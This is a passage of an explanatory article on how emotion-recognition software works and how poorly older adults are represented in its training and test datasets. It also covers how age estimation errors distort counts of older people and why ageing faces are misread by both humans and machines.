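# Missing Older Adults in Emotion-Recognition Data and What It Means for Fairness

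## What does emotion-recognition software do, and what does it learn from?

Affective computing is the field that builds systems to recognise, interpret or respond to human emotion. Its most familiar product is facial expression recognition (FER), software that assigns an emotion label or score to an image or video of a face. Researchers have tried it in hospitals, cars, classrooms, shops and social robots, for purposes such as estimating a patient's pain or detecting a driver's fatigue. Nearly all such software learns from examples. Developers gather recordings of people, label each one with an emotion, and adjust a program until its answers match the labels.

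The choice of people in the datasets therefore matters. Gunes and Churamani (2023) report in *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* that openly available face datasets generally show young and middle-aged adults, and that data on older people are harder to obtain. Whether this harms older people who encounter the finished system depends on what the software does with a face and how its developers decided that it worked.

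### From a photograph to a score

*OpenFace 3.0* (Hu, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) describes a free toolkit of fairly typical design. The toolkit would process a photograph of a woman smiling slightly at her kitchen table as follows.

The software first detects faces. A neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that are set during training) scans the picture and returns a box around each face it finds, with a confidence value. If it finds no face, the process stops. Faces can also be lost this way when developers prepare training data. Kırbız (2026), in *Improving Facial Emotion Recognition through Dataset Merging and Balanced Training Strategies*, merged three public datasets into one of 39,134 images. The aligned version of that dataset excludes every image in which the detector found no face. A system trained only on aligned faces therefore never learns from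 the faces the detector missed.

Next, the software aligns the face. It uses the detector's marks for the eyes, nose and corners of the mouth to turn and rescale the face so that these points fall in roughly the same places in every image. OpenFace then locates a denser set of landmarks along the brows, eyelids, lips and jaw. Its training datasets have 68 or 98 landmarks marked on each face. For each landmark, a network produces a heatmap, a grid of probabilities for where the point lies, and the software takes the probability-weighted average position.

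The third step is feature extraction, which reduces the aligned face to a list of numbers. Engineers once wrote the formulas for these numbers by hand to measure edges and texture. Modern networks learn their own formulas in training, so a curved mouth or a furrow between the brows influences the numbers to the extent that it helped predict the training labels. Hu and colleagues started with a network already trained to tell people apart, adjusted it for expressions and related tasks, and appended the landmark positions to its output.

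Last, the system's final layer computes a total for each emotion by multiplying every feature by a weight for that emotion and adding up the results. A function called softmax then converts the totals into shares that sum to one. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each total, then divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the woman's photograph gets a total of 2 for happiness, 1 for neutral and 0 for each of six other emotions. Happiness gets 46%, neutral 17% and the rest 6% each, so the system labels the photograph "happy".

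OpenFace chooses from a fixed list of eight labels: neutral, happiness, sadness, surprise, fear, disgust, anger and contempt. It learned them from AffectNet, a collection of about a million face images from the internet. The people who labelled AffectNet could choose "none" for faces that looked sleepy, bored, focused or ashamed, and did so for 35,322 images (Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor, 2017). A recogniser with only eight outputs has no such option, so it assigns one of the eight even to someone who is tired or bored. Gunes and Churamani saw the consequence when they tested models trained on public face datasets with people doing simulated office and factory tasks. The models returned "surprise" and unpleasant emotions for people who were merely concentrating.

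Emotion-recognition software can also use inputs other than faces. Speech emotion recognition (SER) infers emotion from a voice recording, often by converting the sound into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the voice carries at each pitch over time, and passing that to an image network. Physiological emotion recognition uses bodily signals such as heart rate, skin conductance or the brain's electrical activity. Text systems use only words, and multimodal systems combine several inputs. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rapid move towards general-purpose models that take in images, sound and text and answer in sentences, so they are not limited to a fixed list of emotions.

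### Describing an emotion, and deciding the right answer

Developers describe emotion in two main ways. The older approach in computing uses categories, usually the psychologist Paul Ekman's six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Many datasets add "neutral", and some add contempt. The other approach uses two scales: valence, which runs from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, which runs from calm to activated. Excitement and relaxation, for example, are both pleasant but differ widely in arousal. AffectNet records each scale from −1 to +1, and in its labelling software the expected range for a happy face was a valence above 0 and an arousal between −0.2 and 0.5. Unlike categories, the scales can show that a smile is faint. But they take more work to label, and people agree less about arousal than about valence, at least when judging still pictures.

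Someone then has to decide which answer is correct for each recording. Researchers call that answer the label, or ground truth, though most labels are less reliable than the second term implies.

One method is to tell an actor what to express. CREMA-D, a widely used set of 7,442 audiovisual clips, came from 91 actors who spoke twelve set sentences in six emotional styles. The intended emotion can serve as the label, but listeners may not recognize it. According to *Utterance Level Feature Aggregation with Deep Metric Learning for Speech Emotion Recognition*, listeners who heard only the audio picked the intended emotion 40.9% of the time, compared with about 17% for random guessing among six options.

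A second method is self-report, the only one that asks people how they felt. For DEAP, a dataset of brain and body signals, 32 people watched one-minute music videos and rated their own valence and arousal. Such questionnaires often use the Self-Assessment Manikin, a set of simple pictures from which people choose the one closest to how they feel. A few datasets instead base the label on what people were shown. In SEED, another collection of brain recordings, the label comes from the film clip, which assumes that everyone finds a sad scene sad.

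The third method, and the usual one for pictures from the internet, relies on annotators, people who look at or listen to a recording and assign its label. Mollahosseini and colleagues hired and trained twelve to label AffectNet, and most images had a single annotator. Two people independently labelled 36,000 of the images and chose the same category for 60.7%. Where they disagreed, the researchers kept the answer that matched the original search term if there was one, which settled 29.5% of the disagreements, and picked at random for the rest. They therefore chose the label at random for roughly 28% of the doubly labelled images, which became the test set.

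Because annotators disagree, a system that differs from the label has not always misread the face, which limits what an accuracy score can mean. In *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, the highest accuracies that Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026) collected for AffectNet are about 68%, and they suspect that disagreement among annotators holds the figure down. Annotator agreement and software accuracy are only loosely comparable, since the annotators chose among eleven options and the software among seven or eight.

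Georgiou and colleagues also separate two goals that people conflate in everyday speech. Recognising an expression means naming what a face displays, while inferring a person's state means estimating something nobody can observe directly, such as felt sadness or pain. Annotators' labels support recognition, but it is still disputed whether expressions reveal feelings reliably enough for inference.

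### Training, testing and keeping score

Developers divide their labelled examples into three parts. The network adjusts its weights on the training set, and the developers use the validation set to choose among versions and settings. They keep the test set aside until the end, as a stand-in for the people the system will later be used on. In AffectNet, the validation set holds 500 images of each category, the test set is the doubly labelled group, and the rest is for training.

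The training and test data have to contain different people as well as different recordings. Kumari, Raghav and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid CNN-embedding fusion with MFCC-SVM for speech emotion recognition*, tested this with the CREMA-D voices. They divided the clips first at random, so that one actor's voice could turn up in both training and test, and then by actor, so that every test voice was new. They repeated each run five times. With the clips divided by actor, their best model's F1-based score (explained below) fell from 62.0% to 58.1%, and the score of a simpler network that worked from spectrograms fell from 50.2% to 42.7%, because part of the models' earlier performance had come from familiarity with particular speakers.

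Studies in this literature often use four measures, which one example can illustrate. A test set might have 100 faces, 10 of them labeled "sad". The system classifies 8 faces as sad, and 6 of those have that label.

| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all 100 answers is right? | (6 + 88) / 100 = 94% |
| Precision | Of the faces the system called sad, how many have that label? | 6 / 8 = 75% |
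| Recall | Of the faces labelled sad, how many did the system find? | 6 / 10 = 60% |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 67% |

The 94% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never answered "sad" would reach 90%. Real test sets are similarly unbalanced. For example, AffectNet's has more than 11,000 happy faces and about 1,000 contemptuous ones. Researchers therefore often report the macro average of F1, which gives every emotion equal weight, however rare. In the example, F1 is 67% for "sad" and 97% for "not sad", so the macro average is 82%.

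Valence and arousal need a different measure because a predicted number is seldom exactly right. A common choice is the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions and labels match exactly and drops when predictions are consistently too high or too low. The coefficient between AffectNet's annotators was 0.82 for valence and 0.55 for arousal.

### Who counts as an older adult

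"Older adult" means a person aged 65 or over, except where a study sets its own limit, as studies often do. The oldest-old are people aged 85 or over. Sixty-five is the traditional pension age in many countries and a common dividing line in population statistics, though the United Nations usually counts from 60. Researchers who start at 50 probably do so more because of the data than because of any theory of ageing. If hardly anyone in a dataset is past middle age, a researcher who starts at 65 has almost nobody to analyse. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga (2023), in *Towards affective computing that works for everyone*, reviewed 26 laboratory datasets and treated "50 and up" as the older groups. Mollahosseini and colleagues put everyone aged 50 or over in their top age band, using ages that a program estimated from a sample of the pictures.

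Wide age bands are also a problem for older adults. A bracket from 60 to 95 covers thirty-five years, yet few researchers would put 20-year-olds and 55-year-olds in one group. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Based Facial Expression Recognition for the Elderly*, also cite an earlier review that found that the effects of ageing on the face vary considerably from person to person. Illness adds to this variation because Alzheimer's disease can impair facial expression and Parkinson's disease can alter speech, and both become more common with age.

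A single average for all older adults can hide these differences. Suppose a study tests 90 people aged 60 to 74 and 10 people aged 85 or over, with one photograph each, and the system is right for 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. The study would report 77% accuracy for "older adults", which is close to the result for the younger group but far above the result for the oldest. The oldest-old are also a large group. Gaya-Morey and colleagues cite a projection of 265 million people aged 80 or over by the mid-2030s.

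### Why a score does not travel

A test result describes how software performs on the kinds of people and recordings in the test. Georgiou and colleagues report that one face model reached 92.2% accuracy on RAF-DB after training on other images from that collection, but only 76.2% on the same test after training on AffectNet. Both collections consist of face photographs from the internet, sorted into much the same emotions. Differences in how people labelled the images probably explain some of the drop, so it does not measure the effect of unfamiliar faces alone. Still, a high score on one collection is little guarantee of a high score on another.

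Leaving older adults out of the data causes problems in both training and testing. If they are missing from training, the network has no examples from which to learn that a crease or a lowered eyelid may mean something different at 80 than at 25. If they are missing from the test, nobody finds out whether that matters. Including only a few doesn't solve the problem. If 5 of 100 test faces belong to older adults and the system misreads only those five, the published accuracy is still 95%. If it reads all 100 correctly, the developer still has only five faces' worth of evidence about older people. Judging how well the system works for older adults requires a test that includes enough of them and reports their results separately.

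## How many older people are in the datasets?

To test emotion-recognition software on older adults, a developer needs recordings of older adults and their ages, and both are scarce. Researchers use the term "representation gap" for the difference between older people's share of a dataset and their share of the population the system will serve. For a phone app that everyone uses, the population share is roughly the census figure. In the United States in 2010, people aged 65 or over made up 13.0% of the population and people aged 85 or over made up 1.9%. For a companion robot in a care home, older people's share of the population served is close to 100%.

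### What three surveys counted

Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021) made the broadest search for emotion datasets in *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*. They searched two databases of scientific papers for dataset names in reviews and abstracts, and found 130 datasets published between 1996 and 2020. Of these, 55 contained sound, 48 contained images and 27 contained both. Only 49 came with an age range. On average, the youngest participant in these was about 20 and the oldest about 45, a span of about 24 years. Newer datasets did not cover a wider age range than older ones.

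The researchers also counted how many datasets included anyone from each of five age groups. Early adults, aged 20 to 39, appeared in the most datasets, and fewer datasets included children or people aged 65 or over. This method makes the datasets look more age-diverse than they are, because a dataset with one 66-year-old among 200 students counts the same as one in which half the people are pensioners. It also leaves out the 81 datasets that gave no age range. Those could include more older people, but a team that had made an effort to recruit them would presumably have mentioned it.

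Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga examined 26 laboratory datasets released between 1998 and 2018, with 1,121 people in total. The datasets cover speech, faces, body movement, bodily signals and combinations of these. Seven gave no ages. Fourteen gave a mean age, which was between 20 and 30 in all but one. That one was SAMM, a collection of brief facial movements, with a mean of 33. A dataset with a low mean could still include a few older participants, so the age ranges matter too. 4DFAB, a set of three-dimensional face recordings of 180 people aged 5 to 75, had the widest range, but only 5.5% of them, or about ten people, were in its older category.

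In *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets*, Park, Bernstein and colleagues (2021) studied datasets of faces in general, not only emotional ones. They started with a list of 92 face datasets that other researchers had compiled from 277 publications, read the documentation for all of them, and downloaded the 31 that were still available on acceptable terms. Only 24 had any information about age. Five documented an age range that reached past 65, and one of those reached 85.

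The five datasets were MORPH, CAS-PEAL, the Iranian Face Database, SFEW and RAF-DB. Only SFEW and RAF-DB were built mainly for recognising expressions. Only the Iranian Face Database includes people up to age 85, and about 0.8% of its 616 people, or five, were over 80. Even when a dataset records age, its age groups can be too broad to show how many older adults it includes. One collection put everyone over 60 in a single group, and another began its top group at 31.

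The three surveys overlap, so they are not independent. At least two of them include CK+, a popular set of posed expressions. Their agreement is still persuasive because they counted in different ways, and a fourth count that did not depend on the documentation gave much the same result. For *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) had four people look at the participants in a group of datasets that record facial muscle movements and estimate any missing ages. The 526 participants had an average age of 27, and 71% of all video frames showed someone between 20 and 30. Much of the spread towards older ages came from one dataset of patients with shoulder pain.

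### The best-known collections

The table lists some of the datasets that researchers use most. The figures for the laboratory sets other than CK+ come from Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga. Those for CK+ and RAF-DB come from *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* (2025), in which Gaya-Morey, Manresa-Yee and colleagues compared 24 face datasets.

| Collection | What it records | People | Ages |
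|---|---|---|---|
| CK+ | Posed faces, on video | 123 | 18–50 |
| DEAP | Brain and body signals | 32 | Mean 26.9 |
| WESAD | Body signals from wearable sensors | 15 | Mean 27.5 |
| IEMOCAP | Voice, face and movement of actors | 10 | Not given |
| RECOLA | Voice, face and body signals | 46 | Mean 22 |
| AffectNet | Faces from the web | Unknown; about 450,000 hand-labelled images | Not recorded |
| RAF-DB | Faces from the web | Unknown; about 30,000 images | 0–70 |

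Sources sometimes differ on even these basic facts. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga list 210 people for CK+, while three other papers list 123. The larger figure probably includes everyone the laboratory filmed, and the smaller one only the people in the released data.

Datasets of bodily signals are small because an experimenter has to attach sensors to each participant, and 15 or 32 people is a normal size. Even a proportional share of older adults would not help much. If WESAD matched the 2010 census, it would have two people aged 65 or over, too few to separate the effect of age from individual differences.

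### Guessing ages in pictures from the web

AffectNet and RAF-DB are far larger, but nobody knows exactly who is in them. Mollahosseini and colleagues built AffectNet by entering 1,250 search phrases in six languages into three search engines and keeping the images in which software could find a face. These images came without dates of birth. Some of the phrases mentioned age, such as "astonished senior", so the team made some effort to include older people, but a search term is weak evidence of who appears in the results. MSP-Podcast, a large collection of emotional speech taken from podcasts, has a similar problem because the recordings don't come with speakers' birth dates either.

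Some face datasets can include people's actual ages because they use celebrities, whose age in a photograph can be worked out from their date of birth and the date of the picture. For ordinary people on the web, only apparent age is available, according to *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (2023). Researchers therefore use age-estimation software, which learns from faces labelled with ages, just as an emotion recogniser learns from faces labelled with emotions.

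Mollahosseini and colleagues ran a Microsoft program on 50,000 randomly chosen AffectNet images. It estimated an average age of 33 and placed 13.75% of the faces at 50 or over, but this doesn't show how many were over 65. *Bridging the gap in FER* (Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues, 2025) used a newer program, MiVOLO, whose estimates are off by about five years on average on common test collections. In the comparison of 24 datasets, MiVOLO filled in the missing ages. Across all the images, 55% showed people between 20 and 40, 21% between 40 and 60, 17% under 18, and 7% over 60. By comparison, people aged 60 or over should make up 16.7% of the world's population by 2030. AffectNet is by far the largest of the 24 datasets, so the 7% is mostly an estimate about pictures from the web.

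An average error of five years hides much larger errors for older people. Gao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Aging Bias in Facial Expression Recognition through Subgroup-Aware Data Augmentation*, tested DeepFace, a widely used free program, on UTKFace, a set of about 24,000 faces with age labels from 0 to 116. DeepFace's age estimates were off by about 4 years for people in their thirties, 27 years for people in their seventies and 40 years for people in their nineties. It consistently underestimated the ages of older people. The program is used to measure the shortage of older faces in datasets, but its own age module was trained on pictures of celebrities, few of them very old and many of them younger-looking than their years.

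Gao and colleagues trained a replacement age-estimation model on UTKFace, with a more even spread of ages. Its average error was 7 years overall, under 10 years for ages up to 89, and about 16 years for people in their nineties. They ran it on about 284,000 hand-labelled AffectNet images and found that roughly 6% showed people aged 65 to 84 and 0.3% (973 images) showed people aged 85 or over. Of RAF-DB's roughly 16,000 images, fewer than 100 (under 1%) showed people between 65 and 85, and none showed anyone older. Park and colleagues count RAF-DB as one of only five face datasets that cover older adults, because its official age range reaches 70.

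Given these results, the lower estimate by Hosseini, Fard and Mahoor (2025) in *Faces of Fairness* is almost certainly too low. They used DeepFace on four web collections (AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013 and RAF-DB) and found that about 1% of the pooled images showed people over 54. They acknowledged that the program might be biased but argued that comparisons would still hold because its errors affect all groups equally. That is not true for age, where the error is about six times as large for people in their seventies as for people in their thirties. The 1% also conflicts with the estimate that about 6% of AffectNet shows people over 65. AffectNet supplies well over half of the pooled images, so if that estimate is right, the pooled share would have to be at least 4%, even before counting anyone aged 55 to 64.

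Errors in estimating age can also push the count up. Suppose a collection has 100 people aged 60 to 64 and 50 people aged 65 to 69, and the software puts a fifth of each group on the wrong side of 65. Twenty people move up and ten move down, so the software counts 60 people in the older group instead of 50. Random errors inflate the older group in this way whenever younger people outnumber older ones, while a tendency to underestimate old people's ages shrinks it. Nobody has measured how the two effects balance out in AffectNet. People aged 65 or over probably make up a few percent of the dataset, or about half their share of the American population in 2010 if Gao and colleagues' estimate is right.

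Sorting people into broad age bands is easier than estimating their exact ages. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), a study of computer-generated faces, tested the program FairFace on photographs of people of known age. FairFace chose the right band about 86% of the time, and most of its mistakes put people in a neighbouring band. Software this accurate can show that older people are a small minority on the web, but it cannot reliably identify 85-year-olds.

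About 17,000 of the 284,000 AffectNet pictures, or six percent, show older people. That is far more than any laboratory has taken, so the gap may matter less for faces than the percentages suggest. But most of the pictures, at every age, are happy or neutral, and Gao and colleagues found unpleasant emotions especially scarce among people aged 85 or over. Mollahosseini and colleagues suspect that people prefer to publish cheerful pictures of themselves. A system meant to notice distress in an old person would therefore have few examples to learn from.

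### The collections that do include older people

A few collections contain older people by design, or at least with their ages on record.

| Collection | What it records | People | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifespan (2004) | Posed photographs | 576 | 18–93 |
| FACES (2010) | Posed photographs | 171 | 19–80 |
| TESS (2010) | Acted speech | 2 | 26 and 64 |
| CREMA-D (2014) | Acted speech, on video | 91 | 20–74 |
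| ElderReact (2019) | Spontaneous reactions, on video | 46 | Older adults; exact ages not given |
| Tsinghua (2020) | Photographs | 110 | 18–76 |

FACES is the most important dataset for testing. Its 171 people each posed twice for six expressions, which gives 2,052 photographs. For their study of age bias, Gaya-Morey and colleagues wanted reliably labelled expressions for each age group, so they considered only still images taken in a controlled setting. They found four suitable datasets for children and five for adults under 60, but only FACES for people aged 60 or over. It supplied 114 photographs of older people for each expression, two each from 57 people. None of these people was older than 80, and FACES has no surprised faces.

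Lifespan is larger, with more than three times as many people and an upper age of 93, but it has only about two pictures per person, and most do not show the emotions a tester needs. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found 12 angry, 10 surprised and 9 sad pictures of older people in it, and none showing disgust or fear. With only nine sad pictures, misreading one more would lower a system's accuracy on older people's sadness by 11 percentage points. Tsinghua has Chinese faces aged up to 76, but the same group asked for access while compiling their 24 datasets and did not get it.

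All the photographs in FACES and Lifespan are posed. A posed smile may differ from a spontaneous one in which parts of the face move, how strongly and how quickly, so a good score on FACES is weak evidence of how well a model reads an older person's expressions at home. ElderReact, which was meant to be more natural, consists of 1,323 clips from a YouTube channel that films people reacting to videos. The reactions are spontaneous, but they come from 46 people, more of them women than men. All were willing to react on camera for an online audience, so a shy or ill 85-year-old is unlikely to be among them.

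TESS, a collection of acted speech, has many recordings but only two speakers, one of them older. If a system does worse on the 64-year-old's voice, it is impossible to tell whether the cause is her age or something else about her, such as her accent or her way of acting fear. CREMA-D avoids this problem by using 91 actors, but the oldest was 74. For people over 80, among whom hearing loss, frailty and dementia are much more common, the datasets contain only a few posed photographs in Lifespan and whatever ElderReact includes.

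### Why the gap persists

Convenience explains much of the shortage of older people, since university laboratories recruit students, who are nearby and willing. Park and colleagues found information about age for 24 face datasets, and the creators of a quarter of these stated that they had recruited undergraduates. One dataset's 100 participants were described as students at Korea University aged 20 to 30. Psychology studies have also relied on students for decades.

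Some laboratories also exclude older people without mentioning age. WESAD excluded anyone with a mental disorder, a chronic illness or cardiovascular disease, and DEAP described its participants as healthy. There are sound reasons for this, since heart disease and its medicines alter the signals that the sensors record. But a rule against chronic illness would exclude most people over 75. SEED, a collection of brain recordings, chose participants by a personality questionnaire because the equipment picked up weaker signals from introverted people and those with unstable moods. Selection rules that make data cleaner can therefore remove the people on whom the system is most likely to fail.

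Cost also helps keep older people out of datasets. Recording people in a laboratory takes time and staff, and older participants may also need transport, shorter sessions or a visit at home. Collecting pictures from the web is cheaper, but older people have fewer pictures online, and their ages are less certain. Among the face datasets Park and colleagues compared, those that recorded ages in person averaged 315 people, while those that worked out ages from public dates averaged about 169,000, largely because of a few very large celebrity datasets.

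Consent is harder to obtain at the oldest ages. A person with advanced dementia may not be able to follow an explanation of how researchers will store and share a video of their face, so a relative or legal representative has to decide, usually with the approval of an ethics board. Sharing the video is even harder, because anonymising a face removes the expression that made the video useful. Park and colleagues note that even recording exact ages can raise privacy concerns, and they suggest using the age bands of a national census as a compromise. Shared bands would make datasets comparable, but only bands that continue past 65 would show how many people in their eighties a dataset contains.

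The material that laboratories use to produce emotions probably also helps explain why the datasets include so few older people. DEAP's participants, who watched music videos, were 27 years old on average, and SEED's, who watched film clips, were 23. A clip that moves a 23-year-old may leave an 80-year-old indifferent. Datasets such as SEED take their labels from the clips, so the older viewer's recording would be labeled with an emotion that person didn't feel. A laboratory that wanted to include older people would have to find new material, test it on both age groups, and accept that its results were no longer directly comparable with earlier ones.

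The need to compare results may be the most persistent reason older adults are underrepresented. Researchers show that a new method works by testing it on the datasets everyone else used. CK+ dates from 2010 and AffectNet from 2017. The people in them stay the same age while the population gets older, so the representation gap grows each year these datasets remain in use.

Most of the datasets that include older people were made for research on age. Researchers built FACES and Lifespan to study how ageing affects expressions. Of the five face datasets in Park and colleagues' survey that included people over 65, three came from teams interested in tasks such as estimating age. Developers of general emotion software have had less reason to look for older people, and nobody has required them to.

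### Has anything changed since 2025?

Speech data has changed the most. *Experimenting with Affective Computing Models in Video Interviews with Spanish-speaking Older Adults* (2025) used recordings of 78 Spanish speakers aged 65 or over, 54 of them women. Each had two conversations, on subjects such as leisure and nutrition, with what appeared to be a virtual coach but was operated by a person, a method researchers call "Wizard of Oz". The conversations produced 4,529 segments, with separate emotion labels for the sound, the transcript and the face. The paper also uses a second collection of short interviews between people. The 78 older adults were talking rather than posing, and there are more of them than the 57 in FACES. The range of emotion is likely to be narrow, though, because conversations about leisure and nutrition rarely provoke strong fear or anger.

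For *DementiaBank-Emotion*, Jeong, Liao and colleagues (2026) had several raters add emotion labels to existing recordings of speech from people with Alzheimer's disease. This avoids much of the work of recruiting participants and includes a group that most laboratories exclude. But it also ties the data to one illness, so a system trained on them could confuse the signs of Alzheimer's disease with the signs of age.

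Other new recordings of older voices were not made to study emotion. *SeniorTalk* (2025) is a collection of Chinese conversations with very old speakers, and it lists earlier collections, many of them Japanese. Their makers wanted to improve speech recognition for the very old, help robots in elder care, or study how older people take turns in conversation. These recordings could become emotion data if somebody labelled them, but most face collections have no older people to label.

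Little has changed for face datasets. The newest laboratory set among the 24 that Gaya-Morey and colleagues compared is FEGA, from 2022, with 51 people aged 21 to 66. In 2025, the same group used FACES, which was then fifteen years old, for photographs of people over 60. In June 2026, Gao and colleagues looked for older faces in the existing datasets AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW, using software to estimate ages.

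## Why are older faces harder to read, and who decides what they show?

The shortage of older people in the datasets matters partly because ageing marks a resting face in ways that look like facial movement. People misread these marks, including those who label the data. Age can therefore distort both the images a system learns from and the labels developers train it to reproduce.

### How a resting face comes to look emotional

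Researchers describe expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which Ekman and Wallace Friesen introduced in 1978. It breaks an expression into action units (AUs), small visible movements that each come from one muscle or a few working together. AU 4 draws the brows down and together, AU 12 pulls the lip corners up into a smile, and AU 15 pulls them down. A trained coder records which units are present and how strong they are before judging what emotion the combination suggests. Anger, for example, typically combines AU 4 with tightened eyelids (AU 7) and pressed lips.

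A single photograph shows only the traces of facial movement, such as a crease between the brows. Ageing produces similar marks without any movement, because skin loses elasticity, fat and soft tissue shrink or sag, muscles weaken, and the bone beneath the face changes shape. *Through a glass darkly* (Freudenberg, Adams and colleagues, 2015) links frown lines with anger, and *What Facial Appearance Reveals Over Time* (Adams, Garrido and colleagues, 2016) links drooping eyelids and mouth corners with sadness. The last two rows of the table are inferences from the movements that make the same folds and lines in young faces.

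| Change with age | Movement it resembles | Emotion a viewer may see |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical lines between the brows | Brows drawn down and together (AU 4) | Anger |
| Drooping mouth corners | Lip corners pulled down (AU 15) | Sadness |
| Drooping upper eyelids | Narrowed eyes (AU 7) | Sadness or anger |
| Deep folds from nose to mouth | Raised upper lip (AU 10) or smile (AU 12) | Disgust or happiness |
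| Lines beside the eyes | Raised cheeks (AU 6) | Happiness |

Wrinkles are harder to mistake for fear or surprise, because those expressions show in wide eyes and an open mouth, and wrinkles don't create either. People also differ in which wrinkles they develop. Women, for instance, tend to get more and deeper wrinkles around the mouth than men.

In *Functional decline in facial expression generation in older women*, Tanikawa, Takata and colleagues (2019) measured some of these changes with three-dimensional scans of 100 Japanese women aged 18 to 32 and 30 aged 55 to 65, at rest and in a posed smile. The older women's eyelids, cheeks and chins sat lower, their lips were thinner, and the folds from nose to mouth were already deep at rest, whereas the younger women had such folds only when they smiled. Of 185 measurements, 144 changed significantly between rest and smile in the younger women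 and only 66 in the older ones. Part of that difference arises because smaller groups yield fewer significant results. But the distance between the average resting and smiling faces, relative to the variation between individuals, was also far smaller in the older women (0.4, compared with 3.4 in the younger). The effect is probably larger at 80, since these older women were at most 65.

### What people see in older faces

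Most experiments use posed photographs, many of them from FACES, and most find that viewers read older faces less accurately. Riediger, Voelkle and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond “Happy, Angry, or Sad?”*, recruited 154 German raters in three age groups: 20 to 31, 44 to 55 and 70 to 81. Most raters judged about a thousand FACES photographs, scoring each from 0 to 100 on six scales (neutrality, happiness, anger, disgust, fear and sadness). For every scale, young raters saw less of the intended expression in older posers than in young ones. They also saw more unintended anger, sadness, happiness and neutrality in the older posers. Raters used a single scale for only about 36% of the faces. Most expression datasets keep one emotion per picture, so they lose this mixture, which is greater for older faces.

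Wrinkles alone can cause some of the difficulty in reading older faces. In a 2012 experiment that Adams and colleagues describe, Ursula Hess's group at Humboldt University in Berlin used face-modelling software to put identical expressions on young and old faces. Sixty-five young adults rated six faces of each age, showing happiness, anger and sadness. They saw the intended emotion as less intense on the old faces and saw more of the other emotions in them.

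Freudenberg, Hess and colleagues then showed 45 people, mostly students, 36 neutral FACES photographs of people aged either 19 to 31 or 69 to 80, and asked how strongly each face showed seven emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was slightly higher for old faces (0.92) than for young ones (0.77). The difference was larger for anger (1.28 against 0.85) and happiness (0.68 against 0.28). The raters saw more anger in old women than in old men, but less sadness in old women than in young women, so the results do not support a simple rule that old faces look sad.

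The raters might have been applying a stereotype of grumpy old people instead of reacting to wrinkles. To test this, the researchers ran the same photographs through CERT, a program that estimates action units and the likelihood of each emotion. CERT also scored the old faces as less neutral, with more disgust, sadness and happiness. This is some evidence against the stereotype explanation, though CERT learned from examples that people had coded. Adams and colleagues found no significant age difference when they tested 60 other neutral faces with FaceReader, a commercial program, but they had switched on its setting for older faces.

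In another experiment by Freudenberg and colleagues, 43 people aged 14 to 65 searched grids of nine faces for the one that was not neutral. They took an average of 3.7 seconds to find an angry man among old faces and 2.6 seconds among young ones. The age of the faces made no consistent difference to how quickly they found happy ones, since an open smile stands out at any age. Overall accuracy was 98%, so people can still read strong posed expressions on older faces, but may take longer.

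Some researchers doubt that wrinkles are what makes older faces harder to read. Grondhuis, Jimmy and colleagues (2021), in *Having Difficulties Reading the Facial Expression of Older Individuals?*, used FaceApp to make photographs of 20 young people look old and photographs of 20 older people look young. Twenty-eight students then judged all the original and altered photographs, choosing among anger, fear, disgust, sadness and neutral. Compared with real young faces, the odds of a correct answer were 16% lower for artificially aged faces, 51% lower for real old faces and 75% lower for rejuvenated ones. The differences in accuracy are smaller than these odds suggest. In the simplest version of the statistical model, the results correspond to about 86% correct for young faces, 84% for artificially aged, 76% for old and 64% for rejuvenated.

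Grondhuis and colleagues conclude that ageing muscles matter much more than wrinkles, but their results for rejuvenated faces are a problem for that conclusion. Removing wrinkles should have raised accuracy if wrinkles were the trouble, and made no difference if muscles were. Instead accuracy fell further, so the filter probably erased part of the expression as well. The experiment still suggests that the surface of the skin is only part of the explanation, which is compatible with Hess's finding that it contributes.

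The direction of the misreading also varies. In *Emotional expressions of old faces are perceived as more positive* (Hass, Schneider and Lim, 2015), young adults sorted faces that changed gradually from neutral to happy or angry. They called old faces happy at lower intensities than young faces, and angry less often at high intensities. An early study of 14 older people is sometimes cited as evidence of the opposite bias because over 60% of the labels judges gave to neutral photographs were negative, but the judges had to choose from a list that consisted mostly of unpleasant emotions and did not include "neutral".

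Fölster, Hess and Werheid (2014) reviewed the research in *Facial age affects emotional expression decoding* and found that the disadvantage for older faces was common in posed photographs but inconsistent in videos of people talking about their lives or reacting to something. One video study found lower accuracy for older women, another found no significant difference, and a third found that viewers recognised sadness better in older faces. The first and third showed only four young and four older people each, so one unusually expressive person could have changed the result. In another set of videos, of chronic pain patients doing movement tests, viewers attributed more pain to the older patients whether the pain was real, posed, hidden or absent.

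### Do older people move their faces differently?

Wrinkles can make an ordinary expression hard to read, but the expression itself may also change with age. Ko, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Computer-Analyzed Facial Expressions with Age*, filmed 56 Koreans aged 62 to 84 and 113 aged 18 to 39 while they posed six emotions and a neutral face for 15 seconds each. OpenFace 2.0, an earlier version of the toolkit Hu and colleagues describe, estimated the strength of each action unit (AU). The older group scored higher on raised cheeks (AU 6), tightened eyelids (AU 7), smiling (AU 12) and tightened mouth corners (AU 14), and lower on blinking (AU 45).

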